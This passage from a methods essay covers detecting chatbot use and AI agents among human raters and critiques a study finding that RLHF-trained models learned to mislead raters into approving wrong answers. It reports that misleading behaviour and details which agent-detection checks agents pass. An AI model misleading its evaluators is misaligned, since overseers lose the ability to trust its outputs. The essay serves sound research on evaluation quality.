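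The versions combined three wordings with three interfaces. Some workers got no request, some were asked indirectly, by being told to summarise the abstract in their own words, and some were explicitly asked not to use ChatGPT or other AI and given a warning about monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page with copying and pasting disabled. The table gives the classifier's estimate of the percentage of summaries that came from a language model.

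| Request | Ordinary page | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| Indirect | 28.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Explicit | 24.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

An explicit request together with either obstacle cut estimated language model use by almost half. The indirect request had no clear effect. Each version had only about 80 workers, so the figures are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for the 27.6% estimate runs from 21.0% to 34.6%. Chatbots and people's habits have changed since 2023, and the same measures may work less well now.

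The explicit request seems to have reduced admitted use more than actual use. On the ordinary page, the share of people who said they had used ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Low self-reported use after a ban is therefore weak evidence that the ban worked.

Xu and Malkin put their request to answer without AI on a separate page and asked 50 Prolific participants to agree to it. They suspected none of them of using AI, compared with four of 50 in the ordinary version. This difference could easily be due to chance.

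The request had a clearer effect on AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial browser agents on their survey. Claude completed 17 of 30 runs of the ordinary version and none of the 30 with the request. Perplexity's completions fell from 21 to 7, and Gemini refused every time. The agents reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed across all versions, so asking about AI use at the end is worthwhile.

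Asking raters not to use language models can make honest people overcautious. In the summarising experiment, workers who received the explicit request kept a 5.8% smaller share of important keywords, and the result was similar for summaries that appeared to be human-written. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that workers became reluctant to reuse the abstract's wording. In a feedback experiment, a vague ban might discourage raters from looking up a fact.

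The instructions should state which tools raters may use. A rater working in a second language, for example, can't be expected to guess whether a translation tool is allowed, and even researchers disagree about what is acceptable. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 61 of 120 respondents would accept some help from a language model in some situations, most often for polishing language, while 14 said it was never acceptable.

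### Task design, and why ratings are hard to police

Language model use is harder to detect in ratings than in written answers because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a multiple-choice label gives a detector of machine-written text too little text to analyze. A rater may leave signs of having copied the question or left the page, but the click looks the same whether or not the rater used a model.

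A long series of clicks provides more information, but it mainly helps detect raters who copy every verdict from a chatbot. Suppose an honest rater agrees with a popular chatbot on 70% of answers, and a rater who copies it agrees on 95% because chatbots sometimes vary. If each judges 40 answers and the researcher flags anyone who agrees on at least 35, this rule catches 99% of the copiers and flags about 1% of honest raters. It catches only about 2% of raters who copy four verdicts and judge the other 36 answers themselves. Such occasional chatbot use was common in the donated chat histories.

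Researchers could ask raters to explain every rating and check the explanations for signs of language model use, but writing is the part of the task people most want help with. A reasonable compromise is to choose three or four answers at random and ask for a one-sentence explanation of each rating after the rater submits it.

Researchers often recommend short, engaging tasks, but the evidence on length is mixed. In the chat histories, language model use was more common in longer studies. However, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants of using a language model in the 5-minute version of their survey and 2% in the 10-minute version, though with 50 people in each, the difference was not significant.

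Other design choices target AI agents. *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* reports that Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, could complete single-choice questions, sliders and rankings, the formats that feedback experiments use, but not questions that required a video response. Recording a video is a large burden for someone rating 40 answers, and it also identifies them.

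A lighter test, described in Survey Data Quality Lab's *data quality hub*, asks people to watch a short video and type the four numbers it shows. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports Celebi and colleagues' results, in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17% of 240 AI agent runs. The test takes seconds, though it would exclude blind raters unless the researcher offered an alternative. It also does not detect a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot which answer is better.

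Pass rates like these go out of date, so researchers should test their own detection checks on current agents shortly before a study. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), for example, tested eighteen checks on newer agents.

### Blocking copying and pasting

Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk workers. They estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a language model, compared with the 83.7% they suspected in the ordinary version. However, they had to use different evidence for the two estimates. With pasting disabled, 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Some workers who could no longer paste an answer apparently typed anything that would let them continue.

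Such a trade can make a feedback experiment worse. In the earlier example with a chatbot that is hard to fool, unaided raters accepted 40% of wrong answers before training and 65% after, and a 30% share of assisted ratings lowered the measured change from 25 points to 19. If blocking the chatbot made all of those assisted raters approve everything instead, the false positive rate would be 58% before training and 75.5% after. The measured change would then be 17.5 points, which is further from the unaided raters' 25 than the 19 measured without the block.

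Blocking copying also inconveniences honest raters who want to paste a name into a search engine, and showing the text as an image makes it useless to someone with a screen reader. Blocking also removes evidence, because researchers can no longer learn much from who copied what. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copying enabled and recording it, although they expect that a block would work better on platforms other than Mechanical Turk. Recording seems better for ratings as well, since copying the answers may be the only visible sign that a rater used a language model.

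### Logs, self-reports and human judgement

In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed answers from language models in their data. Of these, 41 had expected such answers, and 31 of those 41 had taken precautions. Among the 31, about two-thirds had warned workers, 61% had used attention checks and 32% had disabled copying and pasting. Half of the other ten were unsure what to do. These figures can't show which precautions work, because researchers who prevented model use completely would not be among the 44.

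The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. Speed is a doubtful sign. In the summarising experiment, people who admitted using ChatGPT took 21.9% less time. But suspected users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6 for the others, so a minimum completion time would have missed most of them. The difference between the two groups was not significant.

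Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used a model, so they compared several other signals against self-reports and their copy-and-paste rules.

- Self-reports found 38.8% of the Mechanical Turk workers in the ordinary version. The paste rules had already flagged 89.5% of these.
- Two people read the answers and judged whether a model had written them. Four-fifths of the participants they suspected were also flagged by the reference rules, but 11 participants whom the rules flagged looked genuine to them.
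- Frequent switching to other tabs gave the right classification for 79.9% of participants. This sounds good until one notices that flagging nobody would have been right for 77%.
- Suspected users gave odd answers to a harmless question about whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of 46 chose a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs a fresh test.

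Different signals of automation often flag different participants. In a study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 2.7% of participants had a low score on Google's automatic bot test. Sixteen participants (1.6%) gave an answer that appeared only in text invisible to humans, and only two of them also had low bot-test scores. Either the two signals detect different kinds of automation or many of the flags are wrong.

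The most useful log would record, separately for each model's answers, whether each rater copied an answer, left the page or paused for a long time. An honest rater who checks facts will do all of these things too, so the log can't identify who used a chatbot. But if raters copy 4% of the answers from the model before training and 15% of those from the model after training, the share of ratings made with a chatbot's help has probably risen, and this pattern distorts the measured change most.

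Logging reduces raters' privacy. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record typing, clicks and internet addresses. Researchers should likewise disclose what they record, and collect only what they plan to analyse. Rules based on keystrokes could also wrongly flag raters who dictate their answers.

### How often a flag is right

When few raters use a chatbot, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as in the earlier detector example. For any rate of use:

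share of flags that are right = use × catch rate / (use × catch rate + (1 − use) × false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the raters who use a chatbot and 2% of those who don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 raters.

| | 1% use a chatbot | 30% use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 9 of 10 users | 270 of 300 users |
| False alarms | About 20 of 990 others | 14 of 700 others |
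| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 95% |
| Use among raters who remain | 0.1% | 4.2% |

If 1% of raters use a language model, the researcher would exclude about 20 honest raters to remove nine who use one. This gains little, because that 1% could shift the measured change by at most 1.25 points in the earlier example. The honest raters who are excluded may also be unusual, for instance because they check facts in another window. If 30% of raters use a model, the same detector is well worth using.

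The same arithmetic applies to the video test. If 1% of participants are AI agents, and the test fails 83% of agents and 2% of people, then only about 30% of the participants who fail are agents.

Vendors' figures need the same treatment. According to Retraction Watch, Prolific's bot check flagged none of 124 people in testing. That result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%, so the test alone can't show that most flags are correct when agents are rare. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* offers some reassurance. The check flagged at most 1% of its respondents outside Mechanical Turk, so the false alarm rate there can't be much higher than 1%.

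Prolific's *Authenticity checks* claims that 98.7% of flags from its separate check on written answers are correct, and that the check wrongly flags 0.6% of human answers. The first figure holds only for the mix of human and machine-written answers in Prolific's test. If 1% of a study's answers are machine-written and the check catches 90% of them, about 60% of its flags will be correct.

Requiring two signals helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. Two independent detectors with the error rates in the table would both flag 81% of raters who use a language model and only 0.04% of those who don't. Even if only 1% of raters used one, 95% of those flagged by both detectors would be users. But real signals are rarely independent. For example, a rater who copies an answer to look up a name also leaves the page, which triggers two flags for one innocent action.

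Of the 44 researchers who had noticed answers from language models, 25 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label and six kept them without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest comparing results before and after filtering. A feedback experiment would then report the measured change both for all raters and for only those not flagged for language model use.

### Scoring raters without gold labels

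Zhang and colleagues developed a method that uses only the labels to find raters who copy a chatbot. It measures how much a rater's answers have in common with other people's beyond what a chatbot's answers would explain.

The researcher first asks a chatbot to label the questions, or a sample of them, and groups the questions by its label. Within each group, the researcher calculates how often a rater matches another rater on the same question, and subtracts how often the first rater's answer to one question matches the second rater's answer to a different one. The score averages these differences:

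score = sum over the chatbot's labels of (share of questions with that label × (agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions))

Suppose raters accept or reject answers, and consider only the answers that the chatbot accepted. Two careful raters each accept 70% of these answers and agree with each other 80% of the time. On two different answers, they would match by chance 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so these answers contribute a difference of 22 points. A rater who copies the chatbot accepts all of these answers and therefore matches a careful rater 70% of the time on both the same answer and different answers, a difference of zero. Two copiers always match, so their difference is also zero, although a simple agreement score would rank them as the best raters in the study.

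The method needs several raters per question and many similar questions per rater. It also assumes that cheaters copy a chatbot's label or guess, without adding their own judgement. Finally, it assumes that, after accounting for the chatbot's label, two honest raters' answers have more in common than a copier's answers have with those of an honest rater or another copier.

Zhang and colleagues tested this last assumption with five language models. It held when the researcher and the cheater used the same model. When they used different models, the copied answers often still had a lot in common with people's answers, so a cheater could get a respectable score. If the cheaters' model is unknown, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and using the lowest.

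They then took real labels and replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheaters, who copied a language model, answered at random or mostly chose the most common label. One dataset, which is close to a feedback experiment, has 10,461 comparisons between two language model answers, each judged by two ordinary labellers and two experts. The new method scored a randomly chosen original labeller above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% to 70% for four older methods. In the worst tenth of the simulations, the new method's figure was 77% or lower, while the older methods' figures were 45% or lower, which is worse than guessing. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the new method was only 1 or 2 points better than the best older one.

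The method usually beat its older version when a chatbot labelled half of the questions, and sometimes when it labelled 20%. But the simulated copiers copied every answer, which makes them much easier to detect than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for help. Some of the original labellers may also have cheated.

An 85% success rate is too low for excluding individuals when few people cheat. If two of 200 raters copy a chatbot, each will outscore about 30 honest raters on average. The score can also penalise good raters, because someone who notices errors that most people miss will disagree with the others. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may reward the wrong things if language models become much better than people at the task.

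Feedback experiments usually have gold labels, which allow a more direct check. The researcher can ask several chatbots to judge the same outputs and find questions where they make a mistake that few people make. A rater who repeatedly makes those mistakes has probably used a chatbot. The scoring method is more useful for training data and other ratings without gold labels.

### Payment and penalties

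A fixed payment avoids the temptation an accuracy bonus creates, but higher pay alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In the chat histories, AI assistance was more common in better-paid studies, although those studies may also have been harder. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial, is designed to separate these effects. Its tasks include data labelling, and it randomly varies base pay, bonuses, tools that discourage AI use, and a combination of moral appeals and fines.

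Many researchers punish raters they suspect of using a language model. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. If 1% of raters used a language model and researchers punished everyone flagged by the detector in the base-rate example, more than two-thirds of those punished would be innocent. A rejection also lowers a worker's approval rate and can shut them out of other studies. It is fairer to pay everyone who finishes, as Xu and Malkin did, and to use repeated flags across several studies only to decide whom to invite again.

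## Judging the rater side of a published study

Wen and colleagues reported how many raters they removed from their experiment and why, which few researchers do. Readers can therefore calculate how much the choice of raters could have changed the main finding, that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

### Tasks, training and results

The reading questions came from QuALITY, which the four debate studies also used. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the argument and the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so few raters could have finished one in that time.

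For programming, the model wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a solution was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The gold label was much stricter, since a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which average 34 per problem.

The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models, one imitating the judgements of annotators from the debate study by Khan and colleagues and the other imitating votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded solutions that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot in which their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming result therefore applies best to people who check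 code with a few simple tests. Someone who tried large or awkward inputs would probably catch more errors.

| Setup | Rise in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from annotators | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 24.1 |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 | 23.5 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 | 18.3 |

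Raters approved more answers after the models' training in all three setups, although the answers were barely more often correct. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the gold labels as the reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. The false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the large increases came from the flawed rewards and not from further training by itself.

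Raters judged outputs from both versions of the model without knowing which was which, so fixed differences in leniency between raters should mostly cancel out. No rater saw the same question twice. The remaining concern is who the raters were.

### Hiring, pay and removal

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers on Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each judged ten arguments in a training round and wrote down their reasons. The researchers then removed ten people whose accuracy was too low, in particular those who agreed blindly with the model, and kept 35.

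For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. After a similar round with ten programs, they kept only ten of the 20 people. They removed people whose submissions looked like ChatGPT's and people who were very careless, for example by testing a program with invalid input and concluding that it was wrong.

The researchers also disabled copying in the programming interface, so that raters could not paste the code into ChatGPT. They describe no similar measure for the reading task, where a chatbot could have saved raters a lot of effort. Heavy chatbot use there seems unlikely, though, because a good chatbot given the passage would answer most of the questions correctly, and the raters misjudged 58.5% of the outputs from the model trained on annotators' judgements.

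Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour if they used the full three minutes each time. This gave them a stronger incentive to be careful than most annotators of training data have.

Programmers also stated how confident they were, and their pay depended on both answers:

| Programmer's judgement | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
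| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Under this scheme, raters earn most by always claiming to be certain. Someone who flips a coin and claims certainty makes $5 per program on average, compared with $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities. The scheme may also have affected the false positive rate, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, whereas raters who guessed instead would have accepted some wrong programs from both versions of the model. Evidently not all raters claimed certainty to earn more, since most of the additional false approvals after training came with 75% confidence.

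### Which rules removed noise

Excluding careless programmers mostly removed noise. Someone who rejects a program because their own test is invalid would reject it however convincing it was, so keeping such raters would have made the measured change smaller.

Removing people who submitted ChatGPT's work is also reasonable, because the experiment was meant to measure unaided human judgement. But the method of identifying them is weak, because whether an answer is "ChatGPT-style" is a matter of opinion, and some honest people write like that. Wen and colleagues do not report how many of the ten they removed for this reason and how many for carelessness.

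The reading rule is harder to defend because it may have removed credulous readers as well as people who approve everything to finish quickly. Ten judgements and a few written reasons may not be enough to tell these groups apart.

Wen and colleagues note that companies often use feedback from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on a judgement. Nobody removes those users for agreeing too readily, so the 35 remaining readers are a poor match for Chatbot Arena's voters, though they may resemble a developer's selected annotators fairly well.

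A low score in the training round could also be bad luck. In the main experiment, the readers who stayed were right about 57% of the time on outputs from the pre-RLHF model. If the training round was equally hard, a person with that accuracy would have a 22% chance of getting four or fewer of ten judgements right. Wen and colleagues removed 22% of their readers, so a cutoff at four could have removed about as many people even if all 45 had been equally good. Removal by luck would do little harm, since the people removed would resemble those who stayed. But the researchers also looked at written reasons and at blind agreement, so luck was probably only part of the reason people were removed.

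The researchers were right to remove people before the main experiment, because this avoids the problems of excluding them for their answers to items that count toward the result. However, the researchers do not report which version of the model wrote the ten training arguments. If it was the version after RLHF, the rule would have singled out people whom that model was especially good at convincing.

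### What the removed raters could change

The change among everyone hired is an average of the change among the people who stayed and the change among the people who left. If each rater counts equally, it is

change among all hired = (number kept × measured change + number removed × their change) / number hired

If the ten removed readers had shown no change, as people who approve everything would, the overall change in the first reading setup would be (35 × 24.1 + 10 × 0) / 45 = 18.7 points. For programming, the same assumption gives (10 × 18.3 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 9.2 points, half the published figure, because half of the raters are missing.

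Without any assumption about the removed raters, their average change could be anything from −100 to +100 points.

| Assumption about removed raters | Reading, annotators' reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same change as the others | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| No change | 18.7 | 18.3 | 9.2 |
| Any change from −100 to +100 | −3.5 to 41.0 | −3.9 to 40.5 | −40.9 to 59.2 |
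| Change needed to cancel the overall increase | −84 | −82 | −18 |

The extremes are implausible. A change of −100 points would require a rater to accept every wrong answer from the old model and reject every wrong answer from the new one, which a person who agrees blindly can't do. If the ten removed readers accepted 90% of the old model's wrong answers and between 80% and 100% of the new model's, the overall change in the first setup would lie between 16.5 and 21.0 points.

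A similar guess narrows the range for programming. Suppose five of the removed programmers rejected everything, and so showed no change, while the other five copied a chatbot whose false positive rate changed by between −10 and +20 points. The overall change would then be between 6.7 and 14.2 points. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much a little information about the removed raters would help.

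The extremes are still worth reporting because they show how far a conclusion depends on guesses about people who supplied no data. To cancel the increase in the first setup, the ten removed readers would have had to become about 84 points less likely to accept wrong answers. It is hard to imagine any group doing that, so the direction of the reading result is safe from this problem. For the removed programmers, a drop of only 18 points would have cancelled the increase. That also seems unlikely, but ruling it out requires an argument about who these people were.

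Removing the ten readers also affects the false positive rates themselves. If those readers would have approved everything, the rate among all 45 would have risen from 54.1% before RLHF to 72.9% after it, compared with the published rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. In that case, the removals made people look less gullible than the full group was, and made RLHF look more harmful by enlarging the increase.

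These ranges cover only the people whom Wen and colleagues hired, leaving out those who never applied, and they do not account for chance variation. They also rest on the assumption that everyone would have judged the same number of answers, whereas the published rates may give more weight to raters who judged more.

### The robustness check

To check whether they had happened to recruit a few people who were especially easy for the trained model to convince, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two versions of the model. The rate was higher with the trained version for 71% of raters in the first reading setup, 76% in the second and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests, used to assess whether the average rise could easily be due to chance, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049.

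Nine of the ten programmers got worse. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, nine or more would have got worse only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that a few unusual people among the remaining raters did not produce the whole result.

The size of the effect in programming is very uncertain. The overall error rate rose by 14.4 points, from 31.3% to 45.7%, with a p-value of 0.049. If the average rise per rater was also about 14 points, the 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 29 points.

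The test also compares overall error rates, while the main result concerns the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept. The overall error rate includes those errors and correct answers that raters reject. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and raters accept 40% of these both before and after training. If they reject 20% of correct answers before training and 40% after, their overall error rate rises from 30% to 40% with no change in the false positive rate. The false positive rate did rise in this experiment, but the three p-values don't show how certain that finding is.

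The researchers may have chosen the overall error rate because each rater judged few wrong answers. For each setup, they sampled 250 questions, including about 100 that both versions of the model got wrong. Rating every output once, at the full time limits, would take about 133 hours across the three setups, and the whole human study took 150 hours. Most outputs therefore probably had a single rating, and each rater would have judged only about three of these wrong answers from each version, too few to estimate one person's false positive rate.

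Finally, the test includes only the raters who stayed, so the p-values do not depend on what the ten removed readers and ten removed programmers would have done.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether raters had made less effort with the new model. Programmers spent slightly longer on its solutions (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness is an unlikely explanation for the programming results. The evidence for reading is weaker because raters used the full three minutes allowed for both versions, so any difference in effort would not have shown up in the time they spent.

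### The dispute over the training

The most serious published criticism of the experiment concerns the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training code may account for much of the result. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. Carroll also worked on the study by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot learned to target vulnerable simulated users.

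Chandna and colleagues object mainly that the models lacked part of the text during training on the reading questions. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether an argument was true. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way can still learn to be more convincing, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly more often.

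They then repeated the training that used the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

To separate the effects of these changes, they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main reason the original model didn't improve. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or prompts must explain part of the difference.

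The programming setup had milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and lost their endings. A limit on solution length may also have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, but they ran no new training to test it.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that real raters in a hurry cannot check a long text either, so a reward model without the passage imitates them. They added that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so, and that shortening long inputs is common in training software. They accepted that people could disagree about which deception counts as intended.

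The reply is fairly convincing about the reward models, since the experiment was designed to study weak supervision. It is less convincing about the shortened passages, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text the question is about. The published change of about 24 points is therefore probably larger than a well-run version of the same training would produce.

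None of this makes the human ratings wrong. The raters had the passage in front of them, and they did accept more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the false positive rate for a model trained with the full text is unknown. *Machine Bullshit* also found that misleading language became more common after RLHF, which supports the general concern, but it did not repeat this test with human raters.

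The reading result holds under almost any assumption about the removed raters, but its training setup was unrealistic. The criticism of the training weakens the programming result less, but that result depends on ten of the 20 people hired.

### What a study should report

Most published experiments don't report enough for readers to do these calculations. In *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (2021), Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues examined 171 papers. About 64% explicitly stated the criteria for rejecting work, but only 22% to 32% reported the data or participants they had excluded, and about 10% described dropout.

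Reporting in more recent work on language models is also poor. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 basic details about human evaluation, and gave credit for any mention. More than half reported seven or fewer. About 23% did not give the number of annotators, and 65% did not name the recruitment platform. Only 6% mentioned filtering the data. Readers of the other 94% can't tell whether the researchers kept everyone or removed people without saying so.

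Asking researchers for missing details often doesn't work. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for human evaluations to repeat. Among 116 suitable papers, the number of participants was unclear in 59 and the type of participant in 37. They wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers and heard back about 39% of them. Many who replied no longer had the details, most often because a graduate student had moved on and nobody had kept the files. Only 13% of the papers ended up as candidates for repetition.

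Belz and colleagues then prepared to repeat six experiments and found flaws in five. In one, the researchers had applied improvised attention checks to only some participants. They barred people who failed from doing more work but kept their earlier ratings, and they could no longer say what the checks were. In another, the paper reported that every evaluator did an equal share of the work, but the data files showed very unequal shares.

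A standard form helps, but it can omit how many raters were excluded, which is the information most needed from feedback experiments. Shimorina and Belz (2022), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, proposed a template for recording human evaluations, and Belz and Thomson (2024), in *HEDS 3.0*, revised it. The form covers recruitment, training, pay and quality checks, and they recommend completing it before the experiment begins. But its instructions are to leave excluded evaluators out of the total, so a correctly completed form for the experiment by Wen and colleagues could list 35 readers and ten programmers without mentioning the 20 people removed. The checklist by Ramírez and colleagues covers excluded participants, discarded data and dropout, so it makes sense to use the two together.

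For the raters in a feedback experiment, a report should include at least:

- the target population, the platform and the dates of data collection
- the advertisement, the entry requirements and the pay, including any bonus for accuracy
- the number of people who applied, started, passed each check, finished and entered the analysis
- the exact wording of each exclusion rule, when the researchers applied it, how many people it removed, and which model's outputs they used to test people
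- the measured change with and without the removed raters, or the bounds if those raters never did the main task
- dropout and skipped answers, separately for each version of the model
- the number of ratings per person and the effective number of raters
- the rules on chatbot use and the estimated share of assisted ratings for each version
- the false positive rate before and after training, the rate at which raters rejected correct answers, and a margin of error for the change that allows for differences between raters and between questions
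- the individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater
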